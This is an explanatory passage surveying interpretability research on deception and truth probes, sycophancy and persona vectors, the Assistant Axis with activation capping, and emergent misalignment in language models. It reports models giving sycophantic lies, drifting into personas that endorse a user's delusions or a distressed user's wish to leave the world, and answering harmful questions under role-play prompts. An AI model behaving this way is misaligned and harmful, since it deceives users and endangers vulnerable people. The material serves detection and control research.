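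The instructed directions usually worked better for steering. The judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for each type of deception. On the spontaneous prompts, adding the instructed direction raised the score for made-up answers from 6 to 85, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. The spontaneous direction worked better for omissions on those prompts, raising the score to 88, compared with 76 for the instructed direction.

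The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe predicted spontaneous deception barely better than chance (balanced accuracy 0.53). Perhaps the model represents the incentive to deceive there, and does so similarly whether or not it goes on to deceive. Sentiment and truth were also hard to read with a probe at a position that worked well for steering.

The transfer of 0.89 is encouraging, but Luikham studied only one model, and the two sets of prompts had a similar format. Natarajan and colleagues found larger drops between datasets that differed much more. The judge also agreed with a human on only 82% to 85% of the replies they both labelled.

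### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer more systematically, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. Their statements covered five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
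- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then asked again, with the user claiming to be an expert and naming a preferred answer. If the model switched to that answer, they counted its reply as a lie. In the honest comparison, the user again claimed to be an expert but preferred the model's original answer. Llama switched on 8.5% of the questions.

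In the expectation-inverted set, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected falsehoods. True statements counted as lies because they went against that expectation. This is a broader meaning of "lie" than usual, but it separates literal truth from what the user asked for.

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others, but had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. This is odd for the expectation-inverted set, because a probe for literal truth would rank those examples backwards and score close to 0. A score of 0.55 means the probes followed neither literal truth nor the user's expectation.

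A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, including both kinds of lie. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. They are right that poor transfer doesn't rule out a general direction, but a direction can work in every domain without representing a single concept. Suppose true and false facts have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while honest and sycophantic answers have (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe for facts uses only the first number, so it scores every honest or sycophantic answer 0. The direction (0.71, 0.71) perfectly separates true from false facts and honest from sycophantic answers, though it only adds two unrelated features.

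Probes also detect kinds of lie that were in their training data more easily than new ones. Al Zami and colleagues tested probes on new kinds in Llama 3.3 70B, with different datasets. Probes trained on a single dataset had an average AUROC of 0.73 on the others, and probes trained on all the datasets except the test one averaged 0.85. Varied training data therefore helps with unfamiliar lies, but a sizeable gap remains.

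### A similarity measure that predicts transfer

The ordinary cosine between two probes did not reliably predict whether one would work on the other's domain. It was close to zero for most pairs, including the probes for definitional and empirical truth, which transferred nearly perfectly. The cosine gives every dimension equal weight, but Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupied fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can therefore have a low cosine because their weights differ in dimensions that hardly affect their scores.

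They replaced the cosine with a version that weights each direction by how much the test data varies along it. For probes with weights *a* and *b*,

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. It records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Take *a* = (1, 1) and *b* = (1, −1), whose ordinary cosine is 0. Suppose the first entry of the activations has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The numerator is then 9 − 1 = 8, and each term under the root is 9 + 1 = 10, so the weighted similarity is 0.8. The two probes are perpendicular, yet their scores mostly agree because the first entry dominates both.

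Across pairs of domains, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer (*R*² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which helps explain the close fit. In each pair, one probe was trained on the test domain and classifies its examples almost perfectly, so a probe whose scores correlate with it should do well there too. The measure cannot be used to predict failure on a new kind of lie, because it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

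### Sycophantic lies in base and chat models

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, seems to have made sycophantic lies harder to detect with other truth probes. On these lies, the probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. Two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly.

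Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. That is speculative, because the change and the sycophancy could be separate effects of the same training. The finding matters more for detection, because even 0.74 is too low for a reliable probe.

They also looked for directions specific to one domain. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this several times. The first five directions each worked across the domains. After removing these, and then the directions shared by smaller groups of domains, they still found directions that worked well in one domain but performed close to chance in the others. They describe this mix of general, partly shared and narrow truth directions within the same model as a truthfulness spectrum.

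Directions specific to one domain steered the model better than the general direction. The researchers tested Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured how steering changed the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. The domain-specific directions raised the odds by about 5% on average, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small, and steering mostly changed the model's confidence in answers it already favoured. The test also suits directions derived from facts, whereas the general direction mixes facts with sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the odds even more.

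### When the conversation changes what counts as factual

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B over conversations. They took yes-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and added "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply. They trained a linear probe to distinguish factual from non-factual replies from the activation at that word. They then asked further questions at different points in a conversation.

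Lampinen and colleagues tested their first probe with a conversation in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and that the model should reverse its answers, followed by two examples. The probe then scored false replies to new questions as factual and true ones as non-factual. It had apparently learned to identify the appropriate reply, which is normally also the true one. To separate the two, they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, labelling replies by whether they were actually true. The new direction therefore had to identify true replies whether or not the model was supposed to reverse its answers.

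Even this direction inverted in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After a few turns, false replies to questions about these topics scored as more factual than true ones, while scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The chakra result is clearer than the consciousness result because the right answers to questions about machine consciousness are disputed.

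Conversations scripted by other sources had much the same effect on the scores as ones the model produced live. When the user asked for science fiction and the model supplied a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores hardly moved. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the model moved them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion version.

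A conversation could also reverse the effect of steering. The researchers tested this with another direction, found just before the reply, that predicted whether the model should answer "Yes". Steering along it made "Yes" more likely on the chakra questions when there was no earlier conversation, but made "No" more likely after the chakra conversation. The effect stayed about the same in the consciousness conversation. So a steering direction tested on short prompts may have the opposite effect later in a conversation. This test doesn't establish that the model uses the factuality direction, which came from a later token.

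### Did the probe fail, or did the model adopt a role?

One possible explanation for the inversion is that the probe learned which reply fits the rest of the conversation rather than which reply is true, after accounting for explicit instructions to reverse the answers. The reply that fits would be the true one on science questions and the false one after several turns of mysticism.

Lampinen and colleagues lean towards a second explanation, that the model adopts a role and its representations change to suit it. Their best evidence is a scripted debate between two copies of a language model about whether they are conscious. The scores swung back and forth as the model took each side, which a lasting change of belief would not explain. The chakra scores also moved part of the way back after one more exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier replies. Stories had only a weak effect,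 which also fits this explanation, because the model narrates a story without taking part in it.

Both explanations can be true. If the direction represents what is true within a role, it won't track what is true in the world whenever the two differ. Ying and colleagues' results on fictional statements support this view. Probes trained on real facts also rank "Peter Pan can fly" above "Peter Pan cannot fly", so they seem to find a direction for truth within a setting, with the real world as the default.

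Under either explanation, the model might still represent the true answer somewhere else while it plays the role. Training on opposite-day examples produced a direction that still separated true from false under that instruction, and training on many role-play conversations might produce one that does so during role-play. A probe could then show that the model was saying something it represented as false. If no such direction were found, the model's claims about chakras would look more like errors than lies, and a better linear probe at the same token would not expose them.

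## Do character traits such as sycophancy have their own directions?

Researchers have found directions that strengthen or weaken many character traits, including sycophancy, altruism and a habit of exaggerating, but no single direction accounts for all sycophancy. Praising the user and agreeing with a false claim have different directions, and in at least one model, so do agreement about facts and agreement about opinions. Directions that have little in common with one made specifically for sycophancy can reduce sycophancy about as well as that direction does.

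### How to make a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard method for finding one in 2025. The refusal experiments contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, whereas this method contrasts two sets of replies that the model writes itself. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang used it to find a direction for altruism in Qwen2.5 7B:

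1. They described the trait in a sentence, as responses that emphasise benefiting other people, often at a cost to the speaker.
2. They wrote five instructions that encourage altruism and five that discourage it. Other studies put such instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, another language model can write them from the description alone.
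3. They had the model answer the same 50 moral dilemmas under every instruction, which gave 500 responses.
4. A second language model, the judge, scored each response for altruism from 0 to 100. They kept a pair only if the supposedly altruistic response scored at least 50 and the other scored less.
5. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each response at one layer, and took the difference in means between the two groups.

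Both groups answer the same questions, so the topic largely cancels out. The judge checks the responses because an instruction doesn't guarantee the behaviour. If some of the "altruistic" responses were just ordinary ones, the difference vector would get shorter but point the same way. Refusals would distort the vector more, because it would then point partly towards refusal. The judge can also remove gibberish. In *Persona Matters* (2026), responses had to score at least 50 for both coherence and the trait, and *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) describes a similar filter.

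### Reading, steering and training with the vector

Projecting the activation at the last token of the prompt onto a trait's vector predicts how strongly the model will show that trait in its reply, so a monitor could flag the trait before the model starts writing. Researchers can also project training examples onto the vector to find those likely to change a model's character.

Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The textbook describes a model that, as it is steered further towards "evil", first gives slightly less ethical advice, then suggests manipulation, and finally produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

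Steering during training is less intuitive, because researchers add the vector for a trait they want to avoid. Suppose training on some data would normally change a model's weights so that its average score along the sycophancy direction rose from 2 to 10. If researchers add 8 units of the direction throughout training, the model already scores 10, so training doesn't shift the weights that way. When they stop adding the vector, the score returns to 2.

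In practice, this method gives only partial protection. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the strength of the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest steering they tried during training, sycophancy still reached 28% in Llama 3.1 8B, 60% in Qwen2.5 7B and 76% in Qwen2.5 14B, and hallucination reached 70–95%. The models stayed coherent and kept their exam scores, but their refusals changed. Each figure comes from a single run, but steering fell short for both traits in all three models. One possible reason is that a vector can replace only the part of the change that lies along its direction, so training can still change the weights to produce the rest.

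### Which traits have a usable vector?

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried the method on 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. They called a trait natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added at most 10 points. They called it steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. They called the rest, which barely responded or yielded no vector, intractable.

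In Qwen, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and 1 was intractable. In GPT-OSS, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and 6 were intractable, including "evil", for which the model refused to write any examples. Sycophancy was steerable in both models. A natural trait may still have a direction, because Zeng and colleagues steered only towards each trait, and a model that already scores 95 on a trait has little room to score higher.

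Directions for different traits can also overlap. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits, reports a cosine similarity of 0.60 between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless". Steering the model towards nervousness also made it more careless, though carelessness increased less than nervousness did. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) therefore treats such vectors as summaries of a representation rather than complete accounts of the mechanism.

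### A direction that favours "Agree"

Sycophancy appears at first to have a stable direction. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found one in each of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. (This is not the Yang group that studied refusal in a reasoning model.) In their examples, users described themselves and their opinions, then asked the model to choose between two answers. The direction pointed from the answer that contradicted the user to the one that matched the user's opinion. A second direction, from a separate set of questions, had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.96 with the first, so the direction depends little on the particular questions, though both sets had the same format.

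Steering along this direction raised the judged sycophancy of free-form replies from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3, but hardly changed it in OLMo 3. Strong steering also made the models answer "Agree" when "Disagree" would have pleased the user. For example, if a user says he thinks well of some line of research and then asks whether most of it is on the wrong track, the sycophantic answer is "Disagree", but steering made that answer less likely. The direction thus partly represents agreeing with whatever statement the model is judging, even if the user rejects it.

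Yang and colleagues also used the direction to screen training data. In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from the stage in which the model imitates example answers, not the later stage in which it learns from people's preferences, which researchers often blame for sycophancy. However, the high-scoring examples contained many words like "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly detect a cheerful tone. Behavioural tests give stronger evidence that the preference stage was not the main source of sycophancy, since the models were already about as sycophantic before that stage as after it.

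### Separating agreement from praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated three behaviours that a general sycophancy direction can mix together. Sycophantic agreement is agreeing with a user's false claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5, when the model can answer correctly. Genuine agreement is agreeing with a claim that is true. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user's claim is true. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so inability to answer could not explain its agreement with false claims.

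The researchers made nine datasets of arithmetic problems and simple facts. For each behaviour, they computed the difference in mean activations between replies that showed it and all other replies in each dataset, then extracted the main direction that the nine datasets shared. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers. This cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat from layer 30 onwards. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models showed the same pattern.

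Steering confirmed that the behaviours can change separately. In Qwen3 30B, the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while neither of the other two changed by more than 1.0 point. Steering was less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9.

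The two kinds of agreement could separate in this way even if the model had no special feature for sycophancy. Two general features would be enough, one for agreeing with the user and one for whether the answer is right. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 3 if the model agrees and −3 if it disagrees, and the second is *t* if the answer is right and −*t* if it is wrong. Sycophantic agreement is then (3, −*t*) and genuine agreement is (3, *t*). If all four combinations are equally common, the difference in means for each kind of agreement points the same way as its own activation, so the cosine between the two directions is

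(9 − t²) / (9 + t²)

This gives 0.99 for *t* = 0.2 and 0.07 for *t* = 2.8. The angle between the directions would therefore grow as successive layers computed whether the answer was right, while the agreement feature stayed the same.

The same two features would explain the selective steering. Adding (3, −*t*) pushes the model towards agreeing and towards a wrong answer. Both changes make the model more likely to repeat a user's false claim, but they counteract each other when the claim is true, so genuine agreement stays about the same.

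The second feature might represent whether an answer matches the one the model would have given by itself. It is probably not the ordinary truth direction, at least in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes for simple facts did little better than guessing on that model's sycophantic lies, even though the two kinds of agreement have separate directions in it. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

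The results were weaker on more natural material. In one test, a user presses a false assumption over several turns. Steering along the sycophantic direction made Qwen3 30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. But the two directions had similar effects on how often the model changed its position (0.14 and 0.10 more times per conversation). The researchers had no natural test for praise, so the evidence on it comes mostly from compliments they inserted into replies.

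A general sycophancy vector can work despite these separations. If its positive examples contain both flattery and false agreement, the difference in means will point partly along the direction for each, and steering with it will increase both.

### Facts and opinions

Agreement with false claims and agreement with opinions may also have separate directions. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied conversations in which the model first corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. They counted the next reply as sycophantic if the model accepted the claim or endorsed the opinion. The table gives the AUROC of their probes and the cosine similarity between their steering vectors.

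| Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained and tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained and tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Gemma seems to use nearly the same direction for opinion and factual sycophancy, while Llama does not. The steering results match the probe results. In Gemma, each vector worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. In Llama, the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, but the factual vector changed it by only 19.

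Using both vectors on Llama reduced sycophancy further than one combined vector did. Without spoiling the replies, the researchers could lower the rate to 7% for opinions and 9% for facts, compared with 14% and 11% using the combined vector. Some of this gain may come from having many more settings to try, since the strength of each vector can be adjusted separately. Baez and colleagues also warn that the factual and opinion conversations may still differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy. However, the contrast between Gemma and Llama is large even though both models faced the same kinds of conversation.

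### Does steering against sycophancy reduce correct agreement?

A vector that stops a model from agreeing with false claims might also stop it from agreeing with true ones. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this in Llama 3 8B by having users take both sides of each topic. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is deferring to the user. Testing only one side could make a stable preference look like sycophancy. For example, the model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it mostly disagreed with the reverse.

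Buchan subtracted the mean activation for agreement from the mean for disagreement, both taken just before the reply, and added the resulting vector while the model answered. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89% from a baseline of 93%. On correct statements of well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, it fell by 14% from a baseline of 96%. The vector therefore reduced sycophantic agreement far more than it reduced agreement with true statements.

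These results depended heavily on the prompt, which asked the model to talk like a friend in a casual conversation. Under a neutral prompt, the model agreed with only 5% of the sycophantic items even without steering, so there was almost no sycophancy to remove. Adding a smaller amount of the vector under the neutral prompt still cut correct agreement from 100% to 70%.

Buchan found that the activations for sycophantic and factual agreement lay in largely different subspaces, but that the steering direction projected almost equally onto both. This can happen in an example with three numbers, where the first represents yes or no, the second deference to the user, and the third factual knowledge.

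| Response | Activation |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | (4, 3, 0) |
| Factual agreement | (4, 0, 3) |
| Disagreement | (−4, 0, 0) |

The average of the two kinds of agreement is (4, 1.5, 1.5), so the vector from agreement to disagreement is (−8, −1.5, −1.5). This vector weights the second and third numbers equally, so both kinds of agreement have the same score along it, and adding it pushes both equally towards "no". The direction (0, 1, −1) would separate them perfectly, but contrasting all agreement with all disagreement cannot produce it. Vennemeyer and colleagues largely avoided this problem by including genuine agreement in their negative examples for sycophantic agreement.

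The example predicts equal effects, but the effects Buchan measured were very unequal. None of the properties he measured before the reply explained the gap. He suggests that the steering may have different effects as the model writes, or that individual attention heads represent a distinction that becomes blurred in the residual stream. The model may also accept facts by a wider margin, which would be hard to see in agreement rates near 100%, since odds of 50 to 1 and 5,000 to 1 look much the same in 20 trials. Measuring the odds of "yes" directly would test this. The same kind of steering barely reduced sycophancy in Mistral 7B, so the findings so far apply to one model.

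### Ready-made sceptics and judges

Vectors made for other purposes can reduce sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took vectors for a sceptic, a devil's advocate and a judge from an existing library. Each vector runs from the model's default assistant character to that role. They compared these with a targeted vector derived from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers, measuring how much each vector lowered the log-odds of the sycophantic answer to philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion. On average, the three role vectors achieved 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen3 32B.

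The role vectors had absolute cosines of less than 0.17 with the targeted vector. If steering reduced sycophancy only through the targeted direction, and in proportion to the distance moved, a role vector would have less than 17% of the targeted vector's effect for a step of the same length. In Gemma, the cosines were zero or slightly positive. Because the targeted vector points towards sycophancy, steering with the role vectors moved activations either slightly towards sycophancy along that direction or not at all, yet it still made the model less sycophantic.

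The targeted direction is therefore not the only one that controls sycophancy. As with refusal, this doesn't prove that the vectors use separate mechanisms.

The 98% for Qwen is weaker evidence than the 68% for Gemma. In Qwen, random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy on average, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The random vectors' effects also varied so much that those of the three role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Gemma, random vectors had little effect, and the role vectors' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. Kelkar and colleagues needed no sycophancy data to make the role vectors, but they did need it to choose how strongly to steer.

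In a small test of the sceptic and judge vectors, Qwen still gave the right answer on all 16 factual claims, half of them true and half false, so the vectors did not make it contradict everything. But a role's name did not reliably predict its vector's effect. Vectors for a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator did not reliably increase sycophancy. Steering towards a scientist reduced sycophancy in Gemma, whereas steering away from the scientist reduced it in Qwen.

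### Saying and doing

Steering a model with an altruism vector can change its choices as well as its language. *Persona Vectors in Games* tested whether a model steered to sound more altruistic or forgiving also acts that way, using economic games in which the model had to make a choice and explain it. In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector.

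In another game, the model had cost the other player $100 and could pay compensation. The strongest steering tripled the judge's altruism ratings but raised the payments by only half. Strong steering away from altruism did not make the model consistently selfish. Beyond a certain strength, the model gave more in the dictator game, which suggests that selfishness isn't simply the opposite end of the altruism direction.

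Steering with a forgiveness vector moved the model's words and choices in opposite directions in several games. In one, the model could send money to a player who had previously betrayed it. The money would triple, and the other player would decide how much to return. With strong steering, the model talked about slowly rebuilding trust and sent small amounts, around $30. The judge rated these replies very forgiving. Without steering, the model more often sympathised with the other player's difficulties and made more forgiving choices.

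The method for making the vectors may explain this gap. The same judge selected responses that sounded forgiving and later rated the results, so a direction for forgiving language could pass both steps without making the model act forgivingly. A vector computed from the model's choices, for example by contrasting large and small payments, would better test whether generous or forgiving behaviour has its own direction.

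## Is there a direction for the assistant persona, and one for a misaligned persona?

Chat models have a direction that separates their default assistant character from the other characters they can play, and steering along it changes how readily they take on another role. The evidence for a single misaligned persona is weaker. Training a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it behave maliciously in general. Researchers have found several directions that can each induce or suppress this behaviour, but different directions produce different kinds of it.

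Each persona vector in the previous section represents one trait, whereas a persona is a whole character. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by and about many different characters. Post-training then teaches it to play one of them, a helpful assistant. If this is right, the assistant should have a position among the other characters in activation space, and bad training might move a model towards a worse character.

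### A map of 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped these characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used a language model to write 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, oracle and ghost, and five instructions for playing each one. Each of the three models then answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 responses per role.

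A judge model then sorted the responses by how fully the model had taken on the role. A role could yield two vectors, one from responses where the model fully became the character and one from responses where it still called itself an AI. Each vector was the average activation over the response tokens at a middle layer. This produced 377 to 463 vectors, depending on the model.

Lu and colleagues analysed these vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which they vary most around their average, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Suppose four roles have the vectors (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) relative to the average. Each coordinate accounts for half the total variance, but the direction (0.71, 0.71) accounts for 90%, because the first two roles lie far out along it. A single number for each role, its position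 along that direction, therefore describes most of the differences between the roles.

In the real models, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance among roles. That is very few for a space with thousands of dimensions, but the roles don't lie along a single line.

The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role aligned with it, and these values correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Bards, tricksters and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the way in from the consultants' end, but well inside the range on each of the next nine components. The models agreed less on the later components. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collectives such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager, but in Gemma it seemed to run from informal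 to systematic roles.

The components depend on which roles the researchers included. A list with many professionals and many fantastical creatures will tend to produce a component that separates the two, and all three models received the same list. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that this is the main way models distinguish characters. A separate analysis of 240 traits adds a little support, because its first component also separated traits expected of an assistant, such as calm and methodical, from traits such as flippant and bitter.

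### Steering along the Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis is the mean activation for the default assistant minus the mean activation for all the fully played roles. At the middle layer, the axis's cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in every model. Lu and colleagues recommend using the axis rather than the first component because the first component might represent something else in another model.

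They first tested whether steering away from the assistant made the models stop identifying as AIs. They told each model to play one of 50 roles close to the assistant, such as a lawyer or a debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" The models typically still described themselves as language models without steering, but steering made them do so less and less. The identities they invented instead varied, so the other end of the axis doesn't correspond to one character. Qwen, for example, said that it was an economist born in São Paulo. Gemma mostly invented nonhuman identities, while Llama invented human and nonhuman ones about equally often. Very strong steering made Llama and Gemma speak in a mystical, theatrical style.

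They also tested steering towards the assistant, using 1,100 prompts that paired a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. The models gave harmful responses to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions alone. Steering towards the assistant greatly reduced the harmful responses, mostly by making the models give harmless answers rather than refuse. For example, when asked in character how to disrupt a polluting business, Llama suggested a boycott rather than vandalism. The axis therefore reduces harm in a different way from a refusal direction.

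The axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues extracted it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. When the base models continued openings such as "My job is to", steering towards the assistant produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer who had a religious purpose. Post-training may therefore have built the assistant from helpful human characters that the model already represented, and added details such as being an AI.

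### Which conversations cause persona drift?

A model can also move away from the assistant persona without being told to play a role, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had other language models act as users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them on whether they were conscious. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users.

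The model's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on gradual drift. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits brought the model back towards the assistant persona. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing an insider-trading broker, returned to its usual range after several requests for practical explanations, and then refused half the time when asked for help with a fake passport.

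Drift can have serious consequences. A simulated user who believed they had awakened Qwen had mentioned that their family was worried, but Qwen still called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Llama encouraged a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. But distance from the assistant only moderately predicts harm. When Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and then asked a harmful question, its position on the axis correlated with its rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model answered more of the harmful questions as the demon.

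Coding may not keep a model in character for as long as these short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that personas drifted when models worked as coding agents in long sessions, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. Of the 23 models tested, from 10 organisations, some drifted almost immediately, others only after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The benchmark includes proprietary models whose activations outsiders cannot examine, so the drift it found in style and self-description may not be movement along the Assistant Axis.

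### Activation capping

Activation capping prevents drift by setting a minimum score along the axis. If *h* is the activation, *v* the unit direction of the Assistant Axis and *t* the minimum, the new activation is

h' = h − v·min(h·v − t, 0)

If the score *h·v* is below *t*, the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise the score to *t*. Otherwise, the minimum in the formula is 0 and nothing changes. The table compares this capping with ordinary steering for *v* = (0.6, 0.8), where capping uses *t* = 5 and steering adds three units of *v*.

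| Activation | Score | After capping | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (3.8, 3.4), score 5 | (3.8, 3.4), score 5 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | (4.6, 2.8), score 5 | (5.8, 4.4), score 7 |
| (5, 5) | 7 | (5, 5), score 7 | (6.8, 7.4), score 10 |

Unlike steering, capping leaves normal activations alone and moves the others no further than it has to.

Lu and colleagues set the floor at roughly the assistant's typical score and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful responses to the role-playing prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. The reduction is relative, so a model that had answered 65% of the prompts harmfully would still answer about 26% that way. When the researchers replayed the worrying conversations with capping, Qwen no longer endorsed its user's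 delusions, and Llama recognised signs of distress in its user's messages.

I expect a somewhat smaller benefit on new material, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor using results from the same tests. None of the four ability tests measures whether a capped model can still write fiction or play a character when a user legitimately asks for it. The three models are dense and ran without written reasoning. The researchers also doubt that a single linear direction captures the whole assistant persona.

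The floor is also specific to English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted the axis from Qwen3 32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and tended to be lower for languages with less text on the web. Sampling noise can't explain the Swahili result, since two separate Swahili extractions had a cosine similarity of 0.886 with each other. In all 30 other languages, the default assistant's average score along the English axis was below the English floor, so capping would alter ordinary replies.

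However, these differences had little effect on steering, so the English axis transfers to other languages better than its calibration does. In nine languages, steering away from the assistant along the language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis. Strong steering towards the assistant worked about equally well with either axis.

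### Bad advice and general malice

Emergent misalignment is broad malicious behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause at OpenAI. (They are a different group from the two Wang groups that studied refusal.)

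They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice in a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. They then gave it 44 prompts that might elicit malicious answers, and compared it with versions trained on correct advice. The model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Every subject they tried produced such effects, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training responded to training on bad advice in much the same way, so safety training wasn't the source of the problem.

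Wang and colleagues also caused emergent misalignment in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so this training gave the model no malicious text to imitate. Some of the trained models mentioned another character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona". The researchers therefore suspected that the training had amplified a character the model already represented.

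### From 2.1 million latents to ten

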